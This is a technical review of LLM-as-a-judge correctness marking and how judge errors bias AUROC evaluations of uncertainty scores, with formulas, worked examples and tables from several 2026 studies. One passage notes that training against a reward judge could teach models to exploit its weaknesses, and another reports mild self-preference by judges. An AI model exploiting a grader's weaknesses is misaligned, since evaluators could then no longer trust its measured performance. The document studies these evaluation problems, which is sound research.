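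### What happens in a judge call

A judge call is a single request to a language model. A program fills a template with the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer, and adds instructions for marking. The model returns a label, which the program turns into a 1 or a 0.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete template for the judge. The template lists three grades (correct, incorrect and abstention), with examples of each and rules for special cases, and the judge must reply with a single letter. The judge receives only the final answer, without the reasoning that led to it. In one example, the question is about the names of a politician's two children. An answer that gives both names is correct, in any order and even inside a longer biography. An answer that gives only one name, or both names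 and an invented third, is incorrect. An answer that gives one name and admits not knowing the other is an abstention.

Such rules determine many labels in advance. In this template, "hedging and guessing are not allowed" in a correct answer, so a judge may reject "I think it was 1813" but accept "1813". The GPT-5 judge in *Why Don't You Know?* is not given that rule, but it is instructed to reject an answer that offers several conflicting candidates.

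Instructions can also contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues' template requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, but it also lists 1.75 as a correct answer when the reference is 1.73 metres, so the mark for such an answer depends on whether the judge follows the rule or the example. The template in *The Illusion of Progress* has no written rules. It opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, has to infer from four examples that its task is to mark an answer.

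### Judges without a reference, and trained scorers

A judge that is given a reference answer only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing, so it can grade answers to questions it could not answer itself. Without a reference, it has to rely on what it learned in training or look up the facts.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes two ways a judge can fail without a reference answer. It may know nothing about a recent event or an obscure person, and so be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible but false one. It may also have the relevant knowledge and still return a confident wrong verdict. In both cases, nothing in the label marks it as unreliable.

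Badshah and colleagues apply selective prediction to the judge. The judge computes an uncertainty score for each verdict, searches the web if the score is too high, and abstains if it is still too uncertain after the search. With a limit of 20% on wrong verdicts, a Qwen3-14B judge could mark only about 45% of the TriviaQA answers without a search. Badshah and colleagues still needed reference answers to set the thresholds and check the verdicts. One of their three ways of comparing against the references was to use a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which, unlike the first, was given them.

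A trained scorer is a smaller model trained to compare texts, and it returns a number instead of a written verdict. Santilli and colleagues tested AlignScore, a RoBERTa model, which processes text but does not generate it. AlignScore's developers trained it on entailment, paraphrase, fact verification and several other tasks so that its score measures how well one text agrees with another. Santilli and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

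Not all trained scorers work well on answers from language models. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested two, BEM and PEDANTS, on a scale where a right answer should get 1 and a wrong one 0. BEM gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40 and PEDANTS gave them 0.32, while three prompted judges gave them averages of 0.03 to 0.07.

### How often judges agree with people

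Santilli and colleagues had four people mark the correctness of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, covering 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. AlignScore and a prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) matched the human labels best. AlignScore's agreement also stayed high when the researchers changed its threshold. The judge and the answering model were both Qwen2.5 models, so this test can't show how well the judge handles answers from other models.

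*The Illusion of Progress* reports a large advantage for its judge over ROUGE-L on its 200 human-marked answers. It treats wrong answers as the cases to find. F1 then combines the share of wrong answers that a method catches with the share of its "wrong" marks that are justified. The judge had an F1 of 0.832 and ROUGE-L 0.565. The published figures fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 right answers, with these counts:

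| Method | Wrong answers caught, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 130 | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67 | 24 | 86.5% | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 48.5% | 0.14 |

ROUGE-L and the judge caught the same number of wrong answers, so the whole difference between them comes from ROUGE-L rejecting more right answers. The judge still rejected nearly one right answer in five.

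The researchers took into account where the two methods disagreed when they chose the 200 answers, so these figures don't represent ordinary data. The judge marked 55% of the chosen answers correct, compared with 36% to 39% of all the model's answers to the dataset. It would probably have agreed with people more often on a random sample.

The gap between a judge and ROUGE can be much smaller. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests list answers, people labeled 3,313 list items from three models. A GPT-OSS-120B judge agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.793, compared with 0.735 for a ROUGE threshold. List items are short and contain little besides the answer, which suits a method that counts shared words.

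Other researchers have checked newer judges. *Why Don't You Know?* used GPT-5 to judge one-sentence answers to factual questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge answers to questions about little-known facts, and *AMA-Bench* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to judge answers to questions that test AI agents' memory over long tasks.

| Judge | Answers that people also marked | Agreement | Kappa |
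|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 450 one-sentence answers from three models | 98–100% | 0.95–1.00 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Answers from four leading models | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,313 list items from three models | 92.8% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 300 answers from GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | – |

The table is a poor guide to which judge is best because the tasks, instructions and annotators differ. GPT-5's nearly perfect result comes from very short answers labelled by a single annotator, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

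### What the people were asked to do

A judge can agree closely with human annotators and still give wrong labels. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference, ignore their own knowledge and look nothing up, so their agreement figure measures whether a judge compares two texts as a person would. If the reference is wrong, the judge and the annotator can both mislabel the answer and still count as agreeing. These annotators also had to reject an answer whose extra details contradicted the reference, while Ilia and Aziz were more lenient about extra claims.

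Feng and colleagues gave annotators only the question and the answer, and had them check the facts themselves. The answers came from EVOUNA, a collection of outputs from five systems, already labeled right or wrong based on reference answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA are factually right, while about 4% of those labeled right are factually wrong. Two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.74, so they still disagreed on some answers after checking the facts.

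A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans do the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness does not explain the gap. The three experts together predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. The gap should be much smaller for factual answers, since people can disagree more about the quality of a summary than about a birth year.

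### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still make opposite mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had people label 300 outputs from Qwen3 and Llama models on NQ and TriviaQA, then compared five judges with those labels. The table shows total errors across the three training stages they tested.

| Judge | Agreement | Wrong answers or refusals marked right | Right answers not marked right |
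|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.3% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92.7% | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.3% | 8 | 6 |

The agreement rates of Gemini 3.6 Flash and gpt-oss-20b differ by just over one percentage point. Reporting only these rates would hide that Gemini overestimates the models' accuracy on these outputs by 7 points, while gpt-oss-20b underestimates it by 8.

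Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge for their main results, and they find its strictness reassuring because lenient marking can't explain the low error rates they report. This is a fair argument about error rates, but a strict judge still distorts the evaluation of abstention, because a right answer that it marks wrong looks like one the system should have withheld.

Judges given a reference answer are often too strict because they reject valid answers that the reference leaves out. In a set of 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge that could only choose between right and wrong rejected 66 right answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the 66 involved incomplete references. References can also go out of date, for example when someone breaks a sports record after the dataset is published.

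One test used 26 answers that EVOUNA's labels counted as wrong but annotators found factually right. Judges that received only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. A stronger judge would not necessarily fix errors caused by the reference, since a model that follows its instructions perfectly will still reject an answer that contradicts an outdated reference.

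Judges can also be strict outside trivia. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, with an official answer as the reference. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers (15% of the right ones) and wrongly accepted 0.9% (3% of the wrong ones). Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

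Without a reference, judges usually seem to err the other way, by giving wrong answers too much credit. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that found this tendency. It would make sense if judges often accept plausible inventions because they can't tell them from the truth.

### How labels change with the prompt, the run and the answering model

According to the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), slight changes to a prompt can alter a judge's ratings. Feng and colleagues had the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge short answers with three prompts, which asked for a grade on a five-point scale, a score between 0 and 1, or a verdict of right or wrong. The five-point judge gave wrong answers an average of 0.071 and took an average of 0.161 off right ones. The right-or-wrong judge gave wrong answers 0.027 and took 0.198 off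 right ones. Changing the prompt and the form of the verdict thus made the model stricter with both wrong and right answers, but the average of the two errors hardly changed.

Repeating a call can also change the label, since the judge samples its output. The right-or-wrong judge's scores differed by 0.018 on average between two runs on the same answers. If every score is 0 or 1, the verdict changed on about 18 answers in 1,000. In earlier tests with other marking schemes, the least repeatable outputs were "cannot judge" and in-between grades such as "partial". Between 79% and 89% of the answers that got "cannot judge" were correct, so an evaluator who drops them removes mostly correct answers.

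Some models decline to judge much more often than others. With the same three prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra left 8% to 13% of the answers unscored, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left only 0.5% unscored.

A judge that works well on one model's answers may fail on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures this with Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

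Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that marks incorrect answers as correct just as often as it does correct ones has a J of 0, whatever its agreement rate. For the GPT-4o-mini judge in the 200-answer sample, sensitivity is 106/130 and specificity is 67/70, so J is 0.77.

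Fiedler tested two judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test that covers many subjects.

| Subject | Judge | J on answers from Gemma 3 12B | J on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large could hardly separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the confidence interval for J included zero. The same judge did much better on Qwen's biology answers. An evaluator who had checked it only on Qwen would have trusted its labels for Gemma far too much.

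*BenGER* (2026) reports a similar drop for legal reasoning in German. A judge's scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human scores at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on solutions from language models. Testing a judge on human-written text can therefore overstate how well it will mark a model's answers.

### Length, confident wording and a judge's own answers

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* reports that judges of open-ended writing tend to prefer longer texts. This matters for selective prediction because many uncertainty scores also depend on length. When Santilli and colleagues used a prompted judge and AlignScore to compare short answers with a reference, neither gave scores that varied visibly with length. However, the models were instructed to answer in one brief sentence, so the answers varied too little in length to rule out a bias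 on longer ones.

Confident wording can influence a judge's correctness label in two ways. If the instructions include a rule against hedging, the judge can reject a correct answer worded tentatively and accept the same answer stated with confidence. The judge can also favor fluent or confident text without being instructed to. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style might affect both a judge's errors and a model's stated confidence, but they did not test this. A bias toward fluent or confident text probably does more harm when the judge has no reference answer, because a reference gives it a firm basis for rejecting a fluent but false answer.

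A judge may also favour its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), cited by Feng and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour their own text. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol marked its own answers and those of three other models. It marked its own answers as complete on 38.8% of the questions, while people marked them as complete on 36.8%. That gap of 2.0 percentage points compares with 0.9 to 1.5 for the other three models. The difference is consistent with self-preference but too small to establish it, and the four models ranked in the same order as under human marking.

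Fiedler's results don't suggest that judges favor answers from their own model family either. Gemma 4 had a lower J on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, but so did Mistral Large, which suggests that Gemma 3's answers were harder to mark.

### When one model both scores and judges the answers

Some uncertainty scores, such as P(True) and verbalised confidence, are a model's assessment of an answer. If the same model also judges whether the answer is correct, its misconceptions affect both the score and the label.

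Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Ten of the wrong answers rest on firm misconceptions and get a higher P(True) than any right answer, while the other 30 get a lower P(True) than any right answer. The true AUROC is therefore 0.75. If the same model then judges the answers without references, and marks those ten as right but labels the rest correctly, the measured AUROC rises to 1.00, because the only wrong answers with high P(True) no longer count as errors.

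References make this much less likely, since the judge then has a text that contradicts the misconception. If it still accepts one of the ten, the measured AUROC is about 0.77, close to the true value. Santilli and colleagues give essentially this reply. They expect such a judge's errors to correlate with the uncertainty score and possibly inflate the score's measured performance, but they consider the problem limited because the judge makes relatively few errors on factual questions of the kind they studied.

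The reply is convincing for easy questions with short, reliable references, where a judge like GPT-5 disagrees with people on at most 2% of the answers, but it is weaker elsewhere. Santilli and colleagues do not know whether their judge and prompt would work as well on other tasks. A judge with a low overall error rate can also accept a large share of the outputs it should reject. Gemini's 21 false acceptances were only 7% of the 300 outputs, but if 100 of those outputs were wrong answers or refusals, it accepted about one in five of them.

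Uncertainty scoring and correctness judging can overlap even when a model does not mark its own answers. An evaluator might use one language model both to group sampled answers for semantic entropy and to compare the final answer with the reference. If that model tends to treat "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" as equivalent, it will make the samples look more consistent and accept the wrong number.

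Probes can also share a judge's errors, because they can learn systematic errors from their training labels. Santilli and colleagues used the same judge to label the training answers for one of their probes and to mark answers in the evaluation, so that probe scores higher when it reproduces the judge's errors. Human labels, or a judge from another model family, would test that probe more fairly.

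Zhang and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they trained models to answer more accurately. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the rewards during training, which could have taught the models to exploit its weaknesses, so they used gpt-oss-20b to mark the test answers. Its agreement with people stayed between 90% and 92% before and after training. Training can't directly teach models to exploit a judge that supplies no rewards, but two models that learned from similar text may still share a misconception. Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges can't remove an error that all its members make.

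## How marking errors change the result

AUROC compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong, so every marking error corrupts some of the comparisons. The effect depends on which answers are mismarked. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull every measured AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order of the scores unchanged. If they tend to occur on answers with particularly high or low scores, they can make a useless score look better than a good one.

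### Errors unrelated to the score

Santilli and colleagues derive both cases in an appendix. Their derivation considers one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Either or both marks may be mistaken, so there are four possibilities. PPV is the share of answers marked right that are right, NPV is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong, and $A$ is the true AUROC.

| The answer marked right is | The answer marked wrong is | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked right has the lower uncertainty |
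|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | PPV × NPV | $A$ |
| Right | Right | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | $1 - A$ |

The last column relies on an assumption, which is that errors are independent of the score given the true label. Among the truly right answers, those that the judge fails must have the same spread of uncertainty scores as those it passes, and likewise among the truly wrong ones. Two right answers are then equally likely to come in either order, and a pair with two false marks is simply a true pair turned round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

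$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(A - 0.5)$$

Santilli and colleagues call PPV "TPR" and NPV "TNR" in their derivation. These abbreviations usually stand for sensitivity and specificity, which would give different results in the formula.

The factor in the first bracket shrinks the AUROC's distance from 0.5. If PPV and NPV are both 90%, the factor is 0.8, and true AUROCs of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 become 0.82, 0.66 and 0.50, so the best score drops the most. The scores keep their order as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1, which holds for any judge that is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. The version of PRR that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 shrinks by the same factor.

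The main text of the same paper calls the measured value "noisy but *unbiased*" in this case, while the appendix calls it biased toward 0.5. The appendix is correct, because these errors make the measured value too low for any score better than chance, even though they don't favour one score over another.

The result predates its use for language models. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) showed that one can train a classifier to maximize AUROC without knowing how often the training labels are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) gives an equation that reduces to the one above when the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs.

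### Why accurate models are hit hardest

Ielanskyi and colleagues have a simpler formula. They suppose that random noise reverses each label with probability $p$, and get

$$\text{measured AUROC} = A\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

This is the general formula with PPV and NPV both equal to $1 - p$. With such noise, PPV and NPV are equal only if the model gives as many right answers as wrong ones, which the derivation assumes. But most of the models tested in the paper were far from this balance on SQuAD, where a group of judges put the models' accuracy between 74% and 96%.

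Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, its errors are independent of the uncertainty score, and the true AUROC is 0.85. If the model gets half the questions right, the measured AUROC is 0.78. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the judge marks as wrong 90 of the 900 right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Half of the 180 answers it marks wrong are therefore right, so NPV is only 50%, while PPV is 99%. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.49, so the measured AUROC is 0.67.

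| Model's accuracy | PPV | NPV | Measured AUROC (true value 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 98% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The judge and the quality of the score are the same in every row. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that better models are worse at recognising their own mistakes. Using sensitivity and specificity in the formula instead of PPV and NPV would give 0.78 in every row.

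Marking errors also shrink the differences in AUROC between uncertainty scores. At 90% accuracy, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.67 and 0.65, about half the original gap. If the margin of error for a given number of questions stays the same, detecting a gap half the size takes roughly four times as many questions.

For an accurate model, almost all of the drop in AUROC comes from right answers being marked wrong. On the same 1,000 answers, a strict judge that fails 50 right answers and a lenient judge that passes 50 wrong ones both label 95% correctly if they make no other mistakes. A third of the 150 answers the strict judge marks wrong are right, and the measured AUROC is 0.73. With the lenient judge it is 0.83, because the 50 wrong answers it passes have little effect among 900 right ones. However, the lenient judge makes the model's error rate look like 5% instead of 10%. For a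 model that is usually wrong, a lenient judge lowers AUROC more than a strict one.

A dataset's own labels can have the same problem. In a test from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 decided whether 240 answers from the dataset HaluEval were supported by evidence. According to the original labels, 32 of its decisions were wrong, but after people corrected the labels, only four were. An uncertainty score that was high on those 32 decisions would have looked excellent on the original labels, even though 28 of the decisions were right. People mostly checked disputed items, so they may have missed errors that the model and the dataset shared.

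Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare a new test with an imperfect reference test. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that the usual estimate of sensitivity is often too low when the disease is rare. Wrong answers from an accurate model are also rare, so correct answers mistakenly marked wrong can easily outnumber them. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example in which recall and specificity are both 0.8, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of performance, is near zero because the reference is imperfect and one class is rare. Someone who saw only that coefficient might discard a classifier that is good enough for its purpose.

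### When errors depend on the score

The formulas so far give averages over many possible sets of marking errors. An actual evaluation has only one set, and its effect depends on where in the ranking the errors fall. In the ten-answer example, the true marks in order of rising uncertainty were R R R W R R W R W W, with an AUROC of 0.83. Each row below shows the result if a judge mismarks only that answer.

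| Place of the mislabelled answer | True mark | Judge's mark | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | W | 0.64 |
| 2 | R | W | 0.68 |
| 3 | R | W | 0.72 |
| 4 | W | R | 0.95 |
| 5 | R | W | 0.80 |
| 6 | R | W | 0.84 |
| 7 | W | R | 0.81 |
| 8 | R | W | 0.92 |
| 9 | W | R | 0.71 |
| 10 | W | R | 0.67 |

All ten judges are 90% accurate, but the result depends on which answer they mismark. Marking the eighth answer wrong leaves five answers marked right and five marked wrong, which makes 25 pairs. The wrong mark in fourth place has three right marks before it and each of the other four has all five, so 23 pairs are in the expected order, or 0.92. Marking the first answer wrong instead leaves only 16 pairs in order, or 0.64. The result is lower because the first answer had the lowest uncertainty score, so marking it wrong looks like a serious failure of the score, whereas marking the eighth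 wrong fits its high score.

The average over the six rows where the judge fails a right answer is 0.77, exactly what the formula for independent errors gives with a PPV of 1 and an NPV of 4/5. So the formula gives the right average but is little use for predicting any single row. Random errors can disturb a comparison of two scores for the same reason. The scores rank the answers differently, so the same marking error may help one and hurt the other, and the effects cancel only over many answers or many repetitions of the marking.

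Marking errors affect other statistics differently. If the judge wrongly marks the eighth answer incorrect, AURC worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 because the apparent error rate rises. If the judge makes that mistake on the first answer instead, AURC worsens to 0.48.

When the judge is more likely to pass, by mistake, the answers about which the score is confident, the measured AUROC is higher than it would be with independent errors, but it may still be below the true value. Santilli and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that it is too high in this case and too low in the opposite one. For example, the fifth answer in the table is more uncertain than most of the right answers, so failing it favours the score. The measured AUROC is then 0.80, which is above the average of 0.77 but below the true 0.83.

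Ielanskyi and colleagues offer a formula for errors that depend on the answer. Let $r$ be the share of mislabelled answers among those marked right, and $w$ the share among those marked wrong. $A_{\text{ok}}$ is the true AUROC among the correctly labelled answers and $A_{\text{err}}$ the true AUROC among the mislabelled ones. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} \approx (1-r)(1-w)\,A_{\text{ok}} - r\,w\,A_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r + w)$$

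This allows the score to rank mislabelled answers better or worse than the others. It still assumes that a mislabelled right answer is equally likely to come before or after a correctly labelled right one, and the same for wrong answers. The formula was accurate in their simulation on random synthetic data, but it is inaccurate when the errors are at one end of the ranking. For the judge that fails the eighth answer, the formula gives 0.82 instead of 0.92, and for the one that fails the first, it gives 0.74 instead of 0.64.

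### Average and worst case

Amit and colleagues put limits on how far label errors can move AUROC. For $N$ answers, half of them right, and $e$ errors:

$$\text{average shift} \approx \frac{e}{N}\,|2A - 1|, \qquad \text{largest shift} \approx \frac{2e}{N}$$

Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula also gives the average loss in AUROC from random marking errors. With 1,000 answers, 50 errors and a true AUROC of 0.85, the average loss is 0.035, while the largest possible shift is 0.10. Amit and colleagues call random label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers AUROC most for the best uncertainty scores. With 10% errors, even a perfect score has a measured AUROC of only 0.90.

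The largest change that marking errors can cause in the result does not depend on how good the uncertainty score is. A score no better than chance overall may still rank one right answer above every wrong one, and a judge that marks that answer wrong removes all of its correctly ordered pairs. Random errors don't change the result for such a score on average, but errors on particular answers, such as this one, can change it as much as for any other score.

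These limits are for balanced data, and marking errors can again shift the result further when the model is accurate. The strict judge described earlier fails 50 of 900 right answers and marks all 100 wrong ones as wrong. If the true AUROC is 0.85, random errors give a measured AUROC of 0.73. The measured value would be 0.56 if the 50 misjudged answers were the least uncertain of all, and 0.93 if they were the most uncertain. The judge agrees with the truth 95% of the time in each case, so an evaluator cannot tell from agreement alone which of these values to expect.

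The extremes are unlikely in an ordinary evaluation because nobody places errors on purpose, but errors can still gather at one end of a ranking without anyone intending it.

### Mutual bias

An uncertainty score is normally computed without looking at the marks, and a judge doesn't see the score. Santilli and colleagues reason that if the score and the marks are still related beyond what the answers' actual correctness explains, some property of the question or the answer must affect both. They call this a mutual bias, in which the same property leads the correctness function into systematic errors and shifts the uncertainty score.

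Answer length is a likely source of marking errors. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L F1 marks every answer of more than five words as wrong. Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 30 right in each group, and the rule marks the short answers correctly but marks all the long ones as wrong. The table compares three scores, counting ties as half a pair.

| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
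|---|---|---|
| A good score unrelated to length | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Higher for long answers, otherwise constant | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Higher for short answers, otherwise constant | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In this example, length carries no information about correctness, yet it outperforms the good score by a wide margin. Real scores are less closely tied to length, but negative sequence probability tends to rise with length, while perplexity can fall. The same marking rule can therefore make one look better than it is and the other look worse.

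Santilli and colleagues also suggest that rare words can link marking errors to uncertainty scores. Suppose the reference is "kneecap" and the model answers "patella". The model probably gives the rarer word a lower probability, which raises the uncertainty score, and a rule that counts shared words marks the answer wrong. Correct answers that the rule marks wrong would then tend to have high uncertainty scores, which would inflate the measured AUROC of any score based on token probabilities.

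Judges' errors can also be related to answer length. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two standards for marking. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. An answer that gives the right fact and adds a true detail missing from the short reference therefore fails the first standard but passes the second. On 900 human-labelled answers, methods that approximated reference faithfulness erred mostly by failing answers that people had accepted. Asking judges about factual correctness reduced this tendency for most combinations of judge and answering model. Longer answers have more room for extra detail, so a judge that applies reference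 faithfulness may well fail long correct answers more often than short ones.

Question difficulty could be another shared cause of marking errors and high uncertainty. If a judge makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, the answers it mislabels will tend to have high uncertainty. This makes the uncertainty score look better than it is if the judge is strict and fails right answers, but worse if the judge is lenient and passes wrong ones.

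Marking errors concentrated on hard cases can leave the best ranking unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study labels whose chance of being wrong varies from item to item. They prove that the ideal ranking, which orders items by their true probability of being right, still gets the best AUROC on the faulty labels if three conditions hold. First, for every item, the chance of failing it if it is right and the chance of passing it if it is wrong must add up to less than 1. Second, both chances must be highest for items about equally likely to be right or wrong, and fall as the cases get clearer. Third, as items become more likely to be right, the first chance must not grow relative to the second, which is automatic if the two are always equal. The proof covers only the ideal ranking, so these errors can still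 change which of two imperfect scores gets the higher AUROC.

Marking errors caused by answer length may not meet these conditions. Suppose 90% of long answers and 70% of short ones are correct, and a correctness function marks 30% of the correct long answers wrong but makes no other errors. It then marks 63% of the long answers and 70% of the short ones correct. A score that rightly gives the long answers lower uncertainty looks worse than one that gives them higher uncertainty.

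## What experiments found when the marking method was changed

Four studies kept the models' answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the method for marking answers right or wrong. In all four, the ranking of the uncertainty scores changed.

| Study | Scores compared | Models | Questions | Marking methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santilli and colleagues | 8, plus answer length | Four with about 7 billion parameters | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD, SimpleQA | Seven, from word overlap to judges |
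| *The Illusion of Progress* | 6, plus three measures of length | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD | ROUGE-L F1 at 0.3, one judge |
| Ielanskyi and colleagues | 14, including two measures of length | Several families, up to 70 billion parameters | TriviaQA, CoQA, SQuAD | ROUGE, BLEU, many judges |
| Ilia and Aziz | 7 | Four with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | TriviaQA, AmbigQA | People, word overlap, embeddings, two judges |

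### Eight scores under seven marking methods

Santilli and colleagues averaged each score's AUROC over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the ranking of the scores depended on the correctness function. Negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed rank the most. Training may partly explain the changes for the probes, since one was trained on a judge's labels and the other on ROUGE-L labels.

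They also included two baselines that count only the tokens or characters in an answer and treat longer answers as more uncertain. These baselines were competitive with the real uncertainty scores under word-overlap and embedding measures, but came last when judges marked the answers. The researchers suggest that the same effect explains why sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues that marked answers by overlap and embeddings.

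The prompted judge, AlignScore, and ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 gave fairly similar rankings of the uncertainty scores, and these three correctness functions also matched human labels best. Such agreement would be expected if their remaining errors are few and mostly unrelated to the uncertainty scores. It doesn't prove this, because the human labels covered answers from only one of the four models, and the study doesn't rank the uncertainty scores by those labels. The averages can also hide large differences between individual models and datasets.

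### How far perplexity fell

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's performance dropped by 45.9% when a judge replaced ROUGE. The table gives the AUROCs behind this figure, for Mistral on NQ-Open without example answers in the prompt. Three of the scores are computed from the model's hidden states. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ between several samples, while eRank and LogDet measure how widely they spread within one answer.

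| Score | AUROC under ROUGE-L | AUROC under the judge | Place under ROUGE-L | Place under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 1 | 6 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 2 | 2 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.890 | 0.643 | 3 | 5 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 5 | 7 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 6 | 1 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 7 | 4 |
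| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 8 | 9 |
| Spread of the samples' lengths | 0.516 | 0.512 | 9 | 8 |

Perplexity's AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584. The paper reports a fall of 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. The paper does divide by the ROUGE figure when it compares prompts with and without sample answers, so its percentages are not comparable with each other. Neither 45.9% nor 31% is very informative, because a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's apparent lead over chance shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

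ROUGE had marked only 7.8% of these answers as correct, largely the short ones, so a score could do very well by identifying short answers. Length alone ranked first under ROUGE in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy ranked between second and seventh under ROUGE, but first in all six combinations under the judge.

eRank shows how marking answers with ROUGE can mislead someone developing a new method. The researchers had adapted eRank themselves to detect hallucinations, and it appeared to work very well under ROUGE. But it correlated strongly with answer length (0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral), and it no longer tracked errors consistently once the judge marked the answers. The researchers report it as a negative result.

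The drop for perplexity is an extreme case. For Llama, perplexity averaged 0.715 under ROUGE and 0.725 under the judge, and length-normalised entropy rose from 0.547 to 0.617. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, switching from ROUGE to the judge changed the averages for Llama's scores by about 0.03 or less. With the same prompt, Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open still fell from 0.804 to 0.632.

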